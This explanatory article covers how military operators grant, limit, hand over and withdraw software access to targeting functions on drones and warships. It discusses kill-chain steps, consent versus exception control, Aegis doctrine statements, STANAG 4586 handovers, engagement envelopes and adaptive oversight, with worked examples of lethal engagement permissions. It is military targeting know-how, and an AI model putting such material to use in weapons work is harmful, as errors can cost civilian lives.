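# Human-machine teaming in combat: granting, monitoring and withdrawing a machine's access to targeting systems

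## What does it mean to give a machine access to a targeting system?

In human-machine teaming in combat, people share a military task with software that can do parts of it without step-by-step instructions. The software may steer a camera, pick out vehicles in a video feed, follow them, recommend one for attack and, in some weapons, fire. Giving a machine access to a targeting system means permitting it to use some of these functions on an operator's behalf. The permission is usually partial. For example, an air force may let a program point a radar at any time but bar it from releasing a missile.

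### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, and each step contains work that software can do. In American doctrine, targeting is deliberate when there is time to write the target into a plan, and dynamic when the target turns up too late for that. For dynamic targeting, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) lists six steps, together called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists the inputs and required outputs of each step.

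In the find step, sensors pick up something that might be a target, and staff decide whether to pursue it, keep looking or drop it. Software can sweep a camera along a road, go through hours of video and mark whatever resembles a vehicle. Fixing a target means confirming what it is, locating it precisely enough for a weapon, and estimating how long the chance to attack will last. A program can match the object's shape against known types and compute its coordinates. Tracking then has to continue until someone knows what the attack achieved. Software can hold a camera on a moving truck, but if it loses the truck under a bridge, the fix will probably have to start again, and perhaps the search as well.

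The decision to attack comes in the fourth step, confusingly called "target". Staff check the object against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the damage to anything nearby, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Software can rank the candidates, pair each with a weapon, run the damage estimate and make a recommendation. In the engage step, whoever will carry out the order must receive and understand it, and checks on the target's identity continue in case the scene changes. A machine can fly the aircraft into range, release the weapon and guide it. Assessment begins with a first look at the damage. Software can compare pictures from before and after, and propose a second shot if the first clearly missed.

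Three rounds of sorting therefore come before approval and determine what reaches the person who approves. The manual also allows for an aircraft with both sensors and weapons to carry out the first five steps and the assessment by itself, with much shorter coordination and approval.

### One pilot, one aircraft

Suppose a pilot at a ground station supervises one uncrewed aircraft that carries a camera, a radar and two missiles. The software on board can perform nine functions.

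| | Function | Step | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the camera | Find | The camera points at an empty field |
| 2 | Switch on and point the radar | Find | The signal gives away the aircraft's position |
| 3 | Change course within an assigned area | All steps | The aircraft loses sight of the road |
| 4 | Detect and mark objects | Find | A shadow appears on the screen as a vehicle |
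| 5 | Identify an object and compute its position | Fix | A bus appears as a military truck |
| 6 | Follow an object | Track | The track jumps to the next car |
| 7 | Recommend a target and a missile for it | Target | The wrong vehicle heads the list |
| 8 | Power up a missile and load the target's position | Engage | The missile receives an old position |
| 9 | Release a missile | Engage | The missile hits the wrong vehicle |

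Assessment reuses the camera and the identification software, so it needs no new function. The list runs roughly from errors that the pilot can undo in a second to one that nobody can undo. Radar is an exception to this order, because a machine allowed only to switch on a sensor could still cause the loss of the aircraft. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) dates to the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar emitters.

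Real machines of this sort are close to service. In July 2026 the US Air Force tested the YFQ-44A, a jet-powered Anduril drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, by launching an inert air-to-air missile from it at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The onboard software searched for the target, locked on and computed the intercept course, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026). A person on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer carried out the release. The Air Force's own statement, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), reserves the decision to release a weapon for a human operator, but also quotes a general praising the aircraft for executing the sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".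 These descriptions can both be true because deciding to fire and executing the sequence are different functions. A second type, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics, fired its first missile in November 2026, by which time the Air Force had ordered both into production (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

### Access, authority and control

A machine's access to a targeting system consists of what its software can reach. If the mission computer is connected to the missile and has a valid command to send it, the software has access to function 9, regardless of what anyone intended.

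Authority is the right to order the act, and it belongs to people. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, states that commanders and operators have legal authority and an autonomous weapon does not. A commander may delegate authority to a subordinate, but can delegate only a function to a machine and remains responsible for it.

Control is the ability to change what happens. A pilot controls a missile release if pressing the abort button would stop it and the pilot has enough information to decide whether to press it and enough time to do so.

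On an ordinary flight, the three match closely enough that nobody needs separate words for them, but they can differ when something goes wrong. Suppose the pilot approves an attack on a truck, and the software is to release a missile forty seconds later, when the aircraft comes into range. Ten seconds after the approval, the datalink fails. Ten seconds after that, the commander learns that the truck belongs to an aid agency and cancels the attack. Nobody now has authority to fire, but the software still has access to the release function and an approval that looks valid on board. The pilot knows about the cancellation, but the abort button doesn't work because its signal can't reach the aircraft.

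When the link fails, a rule written before take-off determines whether the approval lapses or the missile launches at forty seconds. The pilot is in charge of the aircraft at thirty seconds, but that alone does not determine whether the people in the truck are fired on.

### Permission, consent and exception

Oktenli uses the term "permission state" for what the software may do at a given moment without fresh human input. This can be much narrower than what the machine is capable of. Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission cycle by themselves, according to Just Security, and the company has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each engagement.

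Outsiders cannot tell from a machine's hardware what it is permitted to do, which may be one reason analysts still argue about the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone that Libyan government forces used. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the drone had engaged retreating forces while it had no data connection to anyone. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

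The permission state can also change in flight, one function at a time. In Oktenli's example, a weapon may lose permission to engage but keep permission to navigate, hold a track or relay data. The aircraft above has nine functions, each either open or closed, so it has 2⁹, or 512, possible states. Most of them make no practical sense, such as letting software release a missile but not move the camera, but the pilot still has to know which of the others the aircraft is in.

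A pilot who works this way exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals and limits for an automated system and stepping in when needed, without steering it by hand. Much depends on what the machine does when the pilot does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this management by consent. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it, which the same specialists call management by exception.

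Suppose the software proposes to fire at a truck while the pilot spends fifteen seconds on the radio with another crew. Under management by consent, the software cannot fire without the pilot's approval, so the missile is still on the aircraft when the pilot looks back. Management by exception lets the software fire unless the pilot vetoes it, so if the pilot has ten seconds to do so, the software has already launched the missile by then.

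The labels fit single functions better than whole aircraft. On one flight the pilot might manage the camera, the radar and the route by exception and the missiles by consent. Describing this aircraft as having "a human in the loop" would not show whether the pilot or the machine switches on the radar.

An operator's consent can also cover more than one target. American policy lets an operator select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to engage its members. Just Security describes a case in which a drone swarm sets off after such a formation, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank that the swarm then hunts down, and the Pentagon has not specified how narrowly an operator must define a group.

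### Weapons that fire by themselves and software that advises

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still be autonomous. A weapon with a human in the loop is instead semi-autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), meaning that it engages only targets an operator has selected. The Russian V2U, a munition that can fly and look for a target before it strikes, may have no human in either position. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly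 select and attack targets without an operator.

A human gave the order to fire in the July test. New Atlas attributes this to an American protocol that forbids autonomous weapons release, but that seems to be a mistake. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Air Force describes leaving the decision to fire to a human as a principle of this aircraft programme.

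A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not itself release a weapon, so its recommendations have no effect unless someone acts on them. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) describes one example, Maven, which is American software that detects and tags objects in imagery so that analysts know where to look first.

The example aircraft can fall on either side of this line depending on its settings, with no visible change to the airframe. When functions 1 to 7 are open and the missiles are locked, its software only advises. The aircraft is a semi-autonomous weapon if the software can release missiles but the pilot must approve each release, and an autonomous weapon if no approval is needed.

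### Whether "team" is the right word

Military writers disagree about what "teaming" covers. Nurkin and Siegel count four parts to a team (the human, the machine, their interaction and the interface between them) and include software with no physical form. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, keep "teaming" mainly for tasks in physical space and call shared mental work "collaboration". They define teaming more exactly, as a military process with a feedback loop between human and machine that changes the behaviour of both. For example, the limits a pilot sets determine where the aircraft may go, and the label the software puts on a truck affects what the pilot does next. Full autonomy falls outside this definition because the human is no longer part of the loop after launch.

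An obvious objection to the word "team" is that it overstates how much software resembles a human teammate. Unlike a human wingman, software has no stake in the fight or desire to get home, and it cannot be court-martialed for a bad shot. A pilot who comes to regard it as a colleague may also expect it to notice what a person would, such as an order that makes no sense.

One reply is that the definition requires none of those qualities. Kaushal and colleagues contrast a team with artillery. Barring accidents, a gun crew can predict what the gun will do, and the gun produces no information or behaviour of its own that the crew must account for. An aircraft that sorts trucks from buses produces both, so "tool" is too weak a word for it. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does less to address pilots' expectations, because pilots hear the word "team" in everyday use long before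 they read a policy guide, and the everyday sense suggests a partner who shares the blame.

### Why forces delegate at all

Speed is the reason planners give most openly. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text, and its report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a warning that the pace of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The same chapter forecasts a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

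The number of aircraft also matters. A pilot can steer one aircraft by hand, but under the "loyal wingman" concept one pilot directs a handful of fairly cheap drones that scout, jam, strike or draw fire ahead of the crewed aircraft. Kaushal and colleagues expect AI to let one person direct more units, as automation already does in air and missile defence. This is mostly an argument for handing over the routine functions, because a pilot who had to approve every action by ten aircraft would be responsible for ninety functions at once, and most of the requests would concern cameras.

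Enemies also jam radio links, and a machine that needs constant instructions is useless once its link is lost. In June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the signal. The Congressional Research Service says fully autonomous weapons would be most useful where communications are jammed or unavailable.

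This last reason is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's assurance that a human operator keeps command of its new drones "at all times", because no pilot can command an aircraft without a working link. Somebody has to decide before take-off which of the nine functions the aircraft keeps if the link is lost.

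## How does an operator grant access, and with what limits?

The pilot can choose one of four settings for each of the nine functions on the example aircraft: the software may use the function on its own, use it unless the pilot vetoes it, use it only after the pilot consents, or not use it at all. This allows 4⁹, or 262,144, combinations, compared with 512 when each function was either open or closed. Nobody can work through these one by one in flight, so armed forces group permissions. An operator might select a mode that covers a whole system, follow a standing order on firing, take over part of a drone from another station, load limits before launch, or assign a task that carries its own permissions. Grouping saves time, but the operator may not know every permission in the group they choose.

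### Modes and doctrine statements

Air defence crews have used automatic firing for decades because they may have very little time to respond. A missile that comes over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away at 300 metres per second arrives in about 83 seconds. Naval and land-based systems therefore often offer manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. In manual operation, the crew carries out each step of the engagement. In semi-automatic operation, the machine tracks and ranks threats and prepares a weapon, but a person orders it to fire. In automatic operation, the machine fires at whatever meets its criteria unless someone stops it. Patriot, the American land-based missile system whose automatic mode was involved in friendly-fire deaths in 2003, gives its crews a similar choice.

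The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System combines contacts from a ship's radars, its receivers for enemy emissions and its friend-or-foe equipment into a single track for each target, then ranks the threats. According to a naval training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the system can then display a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons, jam the attacker and launch decoys. It appears to combine and rank contacts the same way in both modes, so a ranked list of threats on the screen may give operators little sign of how much they have delegated.

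The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun, a ship's last defence against missiles. It has its own radar and can handle everything from search to firing. Its criteria for a target are based on movement, such as whether a contact is closing fast on a course that could hit the ship. The crew makes its main decision when it switches the gun to automatic, which may be hours before anything appears. From then on, the crew has to keep friendly aircraft out of the gun's reach, since a friendly jet on the wrong course could meet the same criteria as a missile.

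A destroyer may have airliners, friendly fighters and an incoming missile on its radar at once, so a single on/off switch is too coarse. Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, handles everything from detection to kill and can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, says Aegis's automation "minimizes operator dependency".

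Crews control this automation through doctrine statements, which pair a set of conditions with an automatic action. In an invented example, the action might be to launch a missile at any unidentified contact that flies below 150 metres, closes on the ship at more than 250 metres per second and comes within 30 kilometres. Once the crew enters and activates a statement, the computer checks each contact against the conditions and carries out the action if a contact meets all of them. Crews write separate statements for the radar, the program that evaluates threats and the program that controls the weapons, so they can automate tracking without automating launch.

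In this example, an airliner at 5,000 metres fails the height condition, but a friendly fighter returning low and fast with a failed transponder meets every condition. The crew has therefore given the machine permission to shoot at that fighter, even if they wrote the statement before it took off.

The Navy expects crews to study these settings in advance. Its specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires each manual to explain how personnel insert doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions". Each manual must also describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, for air defence, anti-submarine warfare, surface warfare and shore bombardment.

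Other settings can keep weapons locked whatever the doctrine statements allow. *BATTLE GROUP OPERATIONS*, a Navy training briefing on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes numbered weapon postures that a ship sets separately for each kind of warfare. In postures 1, 2 and 3, no weapon can fire until operators move the system into a more tactical mode. A ship could presumably have an automatic firing rule loaded and still be unable to launch anything. This helps guard against a badly written rule, but a crew under attack has to remember to change the mode.

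### Weapons hold, tight and free

A mode determines what a machine may do. Air defence commanders separately control when crews may fire by issuing one of three weapons control statuses. Under weapons hold, crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under weapons tight, they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

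Suppose a battery detects an aircraft that does not answer its friend-or-foe signal. Under weapons tight, the crew cannot fire for that reason alone, because a missing reply does not prove that the aircraft is hostile. Under weapons free, they can. A friendly pilot with a broken transponder is therefore fairly safe under weapons tight but in serious danger under weapons free.

To follow these orders in automatic mode, software needs a different test for each. For example, a program might require 95% confidence for positive identification and give a contact a 70% chance of being hostile, 20% of being friendly and 10% of being civilian. Under weapons tight, it must not fire because it hasn't identified the contact as hostile, but under weapons free it may fire because it hasn't identified the contact as friendly. Raising the threshold to 99% would make the program more cautious under weapons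 tight but less cautious under weapons free, where it would need stronger evidence that a contact is friendly before holding fire.

The machine's settings can also fail to match the commander's current order. When a commander changes the status by radio from free to tight, the crew loses the authority to fire at unidentified aircraft as soon as it hears the message, but the software keeps its access to the launchers until somebody changes the mode or the doctrine. An operator who is busy with another contact might take a minute to do that.

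### Handing over a drone

Operators can also receive access that someone else already has. One crew may launch a drone, another may fly it to the front, and an infantry company may then point its camera. NATO's STANAG 4586 agreement standardises messages between drones and control stations so that one country's station can operate another's aircraft. EverySpec's *STANAG 4586* (2012) dates the third edition to November 2012, and GlobalSpec lists a later version from April 2017. A draft of the third edition defines five levels of interoperability.

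| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange the drone's sensor data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive the sensor data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

An older NATO slide, FAS's *Interoperability Levels*, presents the levels as cumulative, with level 4 including everything in level 3. The levels are independent in the third edition, so a station can fly the aircraft without controlling its camera, or the reverse. The draft also separates control from monitoring and lets stations divide level 3 by payload. The infantry company could control the camera and see the radar picture without being able to steer the radar.

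A handover begins when a station sends an authorisation request specifying the level, the part of the aircraft, and whether the request is for control or only monitoring. The aircraft, or a ground module that translates for it, replies with what it has granted. If another station already has control, the reply is a refusal, unless the new request is marked as an override. Two stations can control different parts of one aircraft, but never the same payload at once.

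A station flying the aircraft keeps control until it releases control, breaks the connection or is overridden. A station controlling only a payload can also lose control whenever the station flying the aircraft requests it. The infantry company can therefore use the camera only as long as the remote crew is willing to share it. Other stations can tell who currently controls what by listening to the replies.

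The crews must also agree on when to switch the radio connection. Some drones have a single directional antenna, which must turn away from the old station before the new one can take over. For these aircraft, the draft provides a message to coordinate the switch, and the new station can specify in its request that the handover should wait for it.

A soldier with access only to the camera may still influence the aircraft's route. One of the flight modes in the draft is called "slave to sensor", which suggests that the aircraft follows wherever the sensor points.

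Handovers are harder when missiles are involved. Suppose the pilot approves an attack on a truck, then hands the aircraft to another station before the missile is in range. The authorisation request has no field for actions already approved, so the crews need another way to pass on that information. If they don't pass it on, the new pilot won't know why the aircraft is about to fire.

NATO's draft also standardises cameras further than weapons. It includes a general command for stores, which include weapons, but does not define common formats for weapons delivery. Armed drones are to use messages specific to their type instead. The draft also does not define how well operators must be trained or how forces should organise shared control. The U.S. Army has since expanded the handover messages so that several aircraft and stations can interact at once, which makes an agreed procedure for outstanding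 approvals more important.

### Limits set before launch

An engagement envelope is the set of limits on where, when, under what conditions and against which types of target a machine may act. It matters most when the operator expects to lose contact, since the machine then has only these limits to guide it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input.

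Under NATO's draft standard, a station can load such limits by giving each task a number and sending the conditions that apply to it, for instance that the aircraft must do it after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9. Once the station has signalled that its list is complete, the aircraft replies to each condition separately and reports which tasks it will carry out. The separate replies let an operator see which condition has blocked a task. A task numbered zero takes effect immediately.

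During the mission, the aircraft sends a new reply when circumstances make a task impossible or newly possible. Newly possible tasks deserve more attention, because a task that was blocked at take-off may become possible in flight without any new decision from the operator. The operator learns of the change from a status message, or not at all if the radio link has failed.

Limits on time do more work than they seem to. Suppose a pilot lets the example aircraft attack military trucks inside a box 10 kilometres long and 4 wide, for the next 20 minutes. The pilot has looked over the box and knows what is in it. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers 20 kilometres in that time, so anything within 20 kilometres of the box could drive into it before the permission ends. The area from which a vehicle could arrive, including the box, is

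10 × 4 + 28 × 20 + π × 20² ≈ 1,857 square kilometres,

where 28 kilometres is the perimeter of the box and the last term covers the corners. This is about 46 times the area the pilot checked. With a limit of five minutes, the same calculation gives about 259 square kilometres, or six and a half times the box. Real vehicles have to follow roads, so these figures are upper bounds, but the pattern holds. A small box with a generous time limit can give a machine access to many vehicles that nobody has looked at.

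Target type is harder to limit in advance than place or time. The aircraft's position and clock readings will usually be close to correct, so software can reliably check whether the aircraft is inside the box and within the five minutes. Whether something counts as a "military truck" depends on the identification software, and if that software mislabels a bus as one, the machine will treat the bus as inside the envelope. A pilot who doubts the labels can compensate by shrinking the box and shortening the time.

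### Delegating by task

With modes and envelopes, operators have to translate what they want into settings. In the early 2000s, Christopher Miller, a researcher at Smart Information Flow Technologies, proposed that operators start from the task instead. In *Delegation Architectures*, he argues that people have long experience of directing capable subordinates and should direct drones in a similar way. The supervisor stays responsible for the outcome and can give loose or detailed instructions. Each instruction opens a "window of control authority" within which the subordinate may act. The supervisor can limit this authority by requiring the subordinate to check in before certain actions.

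Miller distinguishes five types of delegation. The table applies them to the example aircraft.

| Type | What the software must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot | Find out whether trucks are using the road |
| Plan | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot | Fly along the road from north to south |
| Prohibition | Avoid the action or situation if possible, and report if not | Do not switch on the radar |
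| Stipulation | Include the action or situation if possible, and report if not | Pass over the bridge before noon |
| Policy | Get the best result under stated priorities | Value staying hidden above a sharp picture |

A limit that applies only "if possible" is reasonable for a flight path, since an aircraft may have to cross a forbidden valley to avoid a collision, but it is too weak for a missile. A pilot who forbids the software to fire at a truck near a school needs a lock that holds in all circumstances, and a report after the missile is fired can't replace that. Policy has a similar weakness because it sets how the software trades one good against another, and most commanders would not want to weigh hitting a wrongly identified truck against other goals.

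Miller's main prototype, Playbook, is modelled on sport, where a coach calls a play by name and players who have practised it know most of what to do. It offered three plays for teams of uncrewed combat aircraft: interdiction, airfield denial and the suppression of enemy air defences. The software already had a model of airfield denial, including the need for the aircraft to fly in, attack and fly out. An operator who chose that play still had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually by clicking on a map.

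At that stage the operator could press a button marked "Finish Plan", and a planning program would choose the aircraft and fill in the rest. An operator with more time or less trust could open the play and specify details, such as whether the aircraft should fly in together or spread out. The program checked whether the plan was feasible and reported problems, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

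An operator can make five selections quickly, but those selections also determine many details the operator has not looked at. In the nine-function aircraft example, one click on a play might grant access to the camera, the radar, the route and the missiles. The play's name is a fair guide to its contents only if the operator's understanding of it matches the software's definition. Miller therefore requires a shared language, and also requires supervisors to know what their subordinates can and cannot do.

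A separate prototype handled policy. Commanders gave values to different kinds of message on a crowded military network, such as 0.2 for ordinary weather requests and 0.8 for weather requests from a reconnaissance task to a particular division. The software applied the first rule that matched and used its value to allocate bandwidth. It then compared the value with the policies of more senior commanders, who could set a maximum or minimum or have it averaged with their own. A superior's 0.5 and a subordinate's 0.7 might become 0.6. Averaging works for bandwidth, but it doesn't make sense when a superior forbids a missile launch and a subordinate allows it.

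Neither prototype was complete, and Miller acknowledged that no one had yet tested them rigorously with human operators. Raja Parasuraman, Miller and others then ran experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. They reported that a flexible interface for delegation improved the system's performance when people supervised several robots.

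This result supports giving operators a choice of how much to delegate. However, Miller warns that a poorly matched subordinate can create more work than it saves, and choosing how to delegate also takes attention. The robot flag game also differs greatly from combat, because calling the wrong play killed no one and players did not have to identify anyone before acting.

### Plays for a fighter pilot

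Fighter pilots directing the collaborative combat aircraft that the US Air Force is buying face the problem Playbook was meant to solve. Flying, watching for threats and talking on the radio leave them little attention for steering a drone by hand. A play could be as short as an order to search ahead. The drone's software would work out the route and spacing, subject to prohibitions the pilot or a mission planner had set earlier, such as a ban on turning on the radar before a certain point.

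The play must not authorize the software to release a missile, because the Air Force reserves that decision for a human operator. Miller's incomplete window of authority can accommodate this limit. The play would let the software find and track a target and compute the intercept, then require it to stop and request the operator's approval before release.

In the July 2026 test of the YFQ-44A, a person on the ground gave the order, but the concept has a pilot in the air directing the drones. The test therefore leaves open which of them would answer a drone's request. A ground operator may have a better picture of the situation and more time, but depends on a long radio link. The fighter pilot is closer, but may be dodging a missile when the request arrives. If control were divided along the lines of NATO's levels, one of them could fly the drone and the other could control its payload. Both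 would then need to know who may consent to a launch, and an override by one could cut off the other during an attack.

The number of drones also matters. If four aircraft each need approval only before a weapon release, the pilot handles at most a few requests at a time. Even a well-designed set of plays may stop helping above some number of vehicles, and a robot game cannot show what that number is for a fighter pilot with real aircraft.

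### Grants that change themselves

In all these arrangements a person sets the permissions, even if a mode or play fills in the details. Specialists call automation adaptable when the operator changes how much it does, and adaptive when the system makes the change itself. With adaptable automation, the operator who most needs help may be too busy to ask for it.

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, who worked at the US Army War College, propose an adaptive system for artillery and other ground-based fires in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. A controller would decide, for each target, how many steps people must check. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day. If analysts had to check every target that an image-recognition program found, the targets would wait in a queue while the enemy moved or fired.

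The controller's two inputs are the program's confidence that it has recognised the target and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial. The controller sorts each input into low, moderate and high, but lets a value belong partly to two groups, a technique called fuzzy logic. Nine rules then link the combinations to a level of human involvement. For example, involvement is at its maximum when confidence and risk tolerance are both low, and at its minimum when both are high.

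The paper works through a case in which the dial stands at 33 and the program's confidence at 66. The dial setting counts as half low and half moderate, and the confidence as half moderate and half high. Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule has a value of 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. The text gives moderate involvement for the rule that combines two moderate inputs. Suppose that high confidence with moderate tolerance gives minimum involvement, that high confidence with low tolerance gives moderate, and that moderate confidence with low tolerance gives maximum. The result is then

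0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.5.

Results below 0.25 mean minimum involvement and results above 0.75 mean maximum, so this target receives moderate involvement.

At the maximum level of human oversight, people verify the output of every step. At the minimum level, software handles everything up to the final authorisation. The moderate level works like the minimum, except that a person must inspect the output if the software's confidence falls below a strict threshold or its estimate of the danger to civilians and friendly troops exceeds one. At every level, a person makes the last check and authorises the attack.

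Lowrance and colleagues chose fuzzy logic to avoid sudden jumps, but the last step reintroduces them. When the dial is still at 33 and the program's confidence about a target counts as wholly high, two of the same assumed rules apply with equal weight. The result is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, just enough for moderate involvement. If the commander then turns the dial up slightly, which they might reasonably expect to have a small effect, the result falls below 0.25 and the intermediate human checks disappear for every such target.

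Under the proposal, a commander sets the dial and a named officer authorises each attack, so it is fairly clear who is in charge, even though the system adjusts its own supervision. But the officer may not know how much anyone has checked a given target. Two targets could look the same on the officer's screen even though three people had examined one and nobody had examined the other. An officer who assumes that analysts have looked at both will give the unexamined one less scrutiny than it needs. Showing which checks each target has been through would help, provided the officer has time to read them.

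Relying on the program's confidence is a more serious weakness. The paper notes that a program trained on pictures of exposed vehicles in summer may fail on partly hidden ones in winter. If the program is confident but wrong, the controller would remove human checks from the targets that most need them. Confidence scores also cannot reveal targets that the program has missed entirely, so the proposal relies on analysts sampling the imagery to find them. The paper describes an untested design and lists experiments on its speed and safety as future work.

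A more cautious design would let the system add human checks automatically but require a person to remove them. The software on the example aircraft could start requiring consent when its position data becomes unreliable, and only the pilot could remove that requirement. This would prevent the machine from gaining more access through an adjustment nobody noticed. The design would suit a drone watching a road better than a ship under missile attack, where an extra request for consent at the wrong moment could lead to the loss of the ship. In either case, a rule for restoring lost permissions has to be in place before the mission starts.

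### Setting the permissions for one aircraft

The table below lists the permissions for a mission in which the example aircraft flies to a road, looks for military trucks and may attack them under weapons tight. The middle columns show the settings before and after the aircraft reaches the assigned area.

| | Function | On the way | Over the road | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the camera | Alone | Alone | The pilot can take it back at once |
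| 2 | Switch on and point the radar | Barred | After consent | The signal reveals the aircraft |
| 3 | Change course within an assigned area | Unless vetoed | Alone | A corridor on the way, then the box around the road |
| 4 | Detect and mark objects | Alone | Alone | Marks appear only on the pilot's screen |
| 5 | Identify an object and compute its position | Alone | Alone | The pilot checks the label before any attack |
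| 6 | Follow an object | Unless vetoed | Unless vetoed | Following one vehicle takes the camera off the rest of the road |
| 7 | Recommend a target and a missile for it | Barred | Alone | Military trucks inside the box only |
| 8 | Power up a missile and load the target's position | Barred | After consent | One missile at a time |
| 9 | Release a missile | Barred | After consent | One named truck, within 60 seconds of consent |

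Some of these choices are debatable. A pilot in hilly country might keep the radar barred throughout, because it would attract attention and detect little. Requiring consent for function 8 takes a few seconds, so a pilot chasing fast-moving targets might prefer a veto. Allowing function 9 unless the pilot vetoes it would make the aircraft an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, a much larger step than any other change to the table.

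The settings also reduce the pilot's workload unevenly. Over the road, only three functions require consent, so a pilot with four such aircraft has twelve functions that can generate requests instead of thirty-six. Most of those requests will concern the radar, unless trucks appear. An order of weapons hold would bar only functions 8 and 9, until the pilot received a specific order to attack.

Five of the nine settings change when the aircraft reaches the road, and each change lets the software do more. A position fix could trigger the changes automatically, but if navigation is off by a few kilometres, the aircraft would start recommending targets in the wrong place. Having the pilot confirm the changes is safer, but a pilot who does so while talking to another crew may still believe that the radar and missiles are barred.

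## How can an interface show what the machine controls?

A pilot who confirms a change to an aircraft's permissions while talking to another crew needs a way to check afterwards what the aircraft may now do. The aircraft is out of sight, so the pilot has to rely on a screen. An interface's transparency is how well it lets the operator understand what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Poor transparency can lead to mode confusion, in which the operator is mistaken about which mode the system is in. Researchers have tried to improve transparency with design methods, experiments and prototype screens. Their results suggest that showing operators more information helps up to a point, but nobody has established where that point lies.

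### What the pilot has to read off the screen

Suppose the example aircraft is over the road and the pilot has consented to an attack on one truck. The software will release the missile when the aircraft comes into range. Until then, the pilot needs five pieces of information.

| What the pilot needs to know | What the screen could show | A likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions the software holds | Alone: camera, route, detection, identification, recommendations. Unless vetoed: tracking. After consent: radar, missiles | The pilot thinks the missiles are still barred |
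| Under what limits | Military trucks inside the box; consent for truck 3 lapses in 25 seconds | The pilot thinks the consent has already lapsed |
| What it will do next | Release missile 1 at truck 3 | The pilot is watching truck 2 |
| How sure it is | Truck 82%, bus 11%, other 7% | The pilot takes a guess for a fact |
| How long remains to stop it | 9 seconds | The pilot presses abort too late |

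The time remaining is the hardest of these to get right. Suppose a message that release is 12 seconds away takes 1.5 seconds to reach the pilot, and an abort command takes 1.5 seconds to return. The pilot has 12 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 9 seconds to act. If it takes 3 seconds to read the warning and press the button, 6 remain for deciding. A simple countdown to release would start at 12, and a pilot who waited until it reached 1 would be too late. If the datalink fails, the pilot can no longer abort, but a clock at the ground station could keep counting down.

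The screen also has to distinguish a command the pilot has sent from a change the aircraft has confirmed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator light showed only that the control system had signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed. A pilot who bars the machine from releasing missiles could make the same mistake if the screen changed as soon as the command was sent.

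An 82% confidence score for the label "truck" helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 82 of every 100 objects with that score are trucks. Even then, the score covers only the type of vehicle, so an aid agency's truck could score as high as an army's.

### Coactive design

In 2014, the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson set out coactive design, a method for working out what the people and machines on a team need from one another. Under this method, an interface should have three properties. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and the information the other is working from. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

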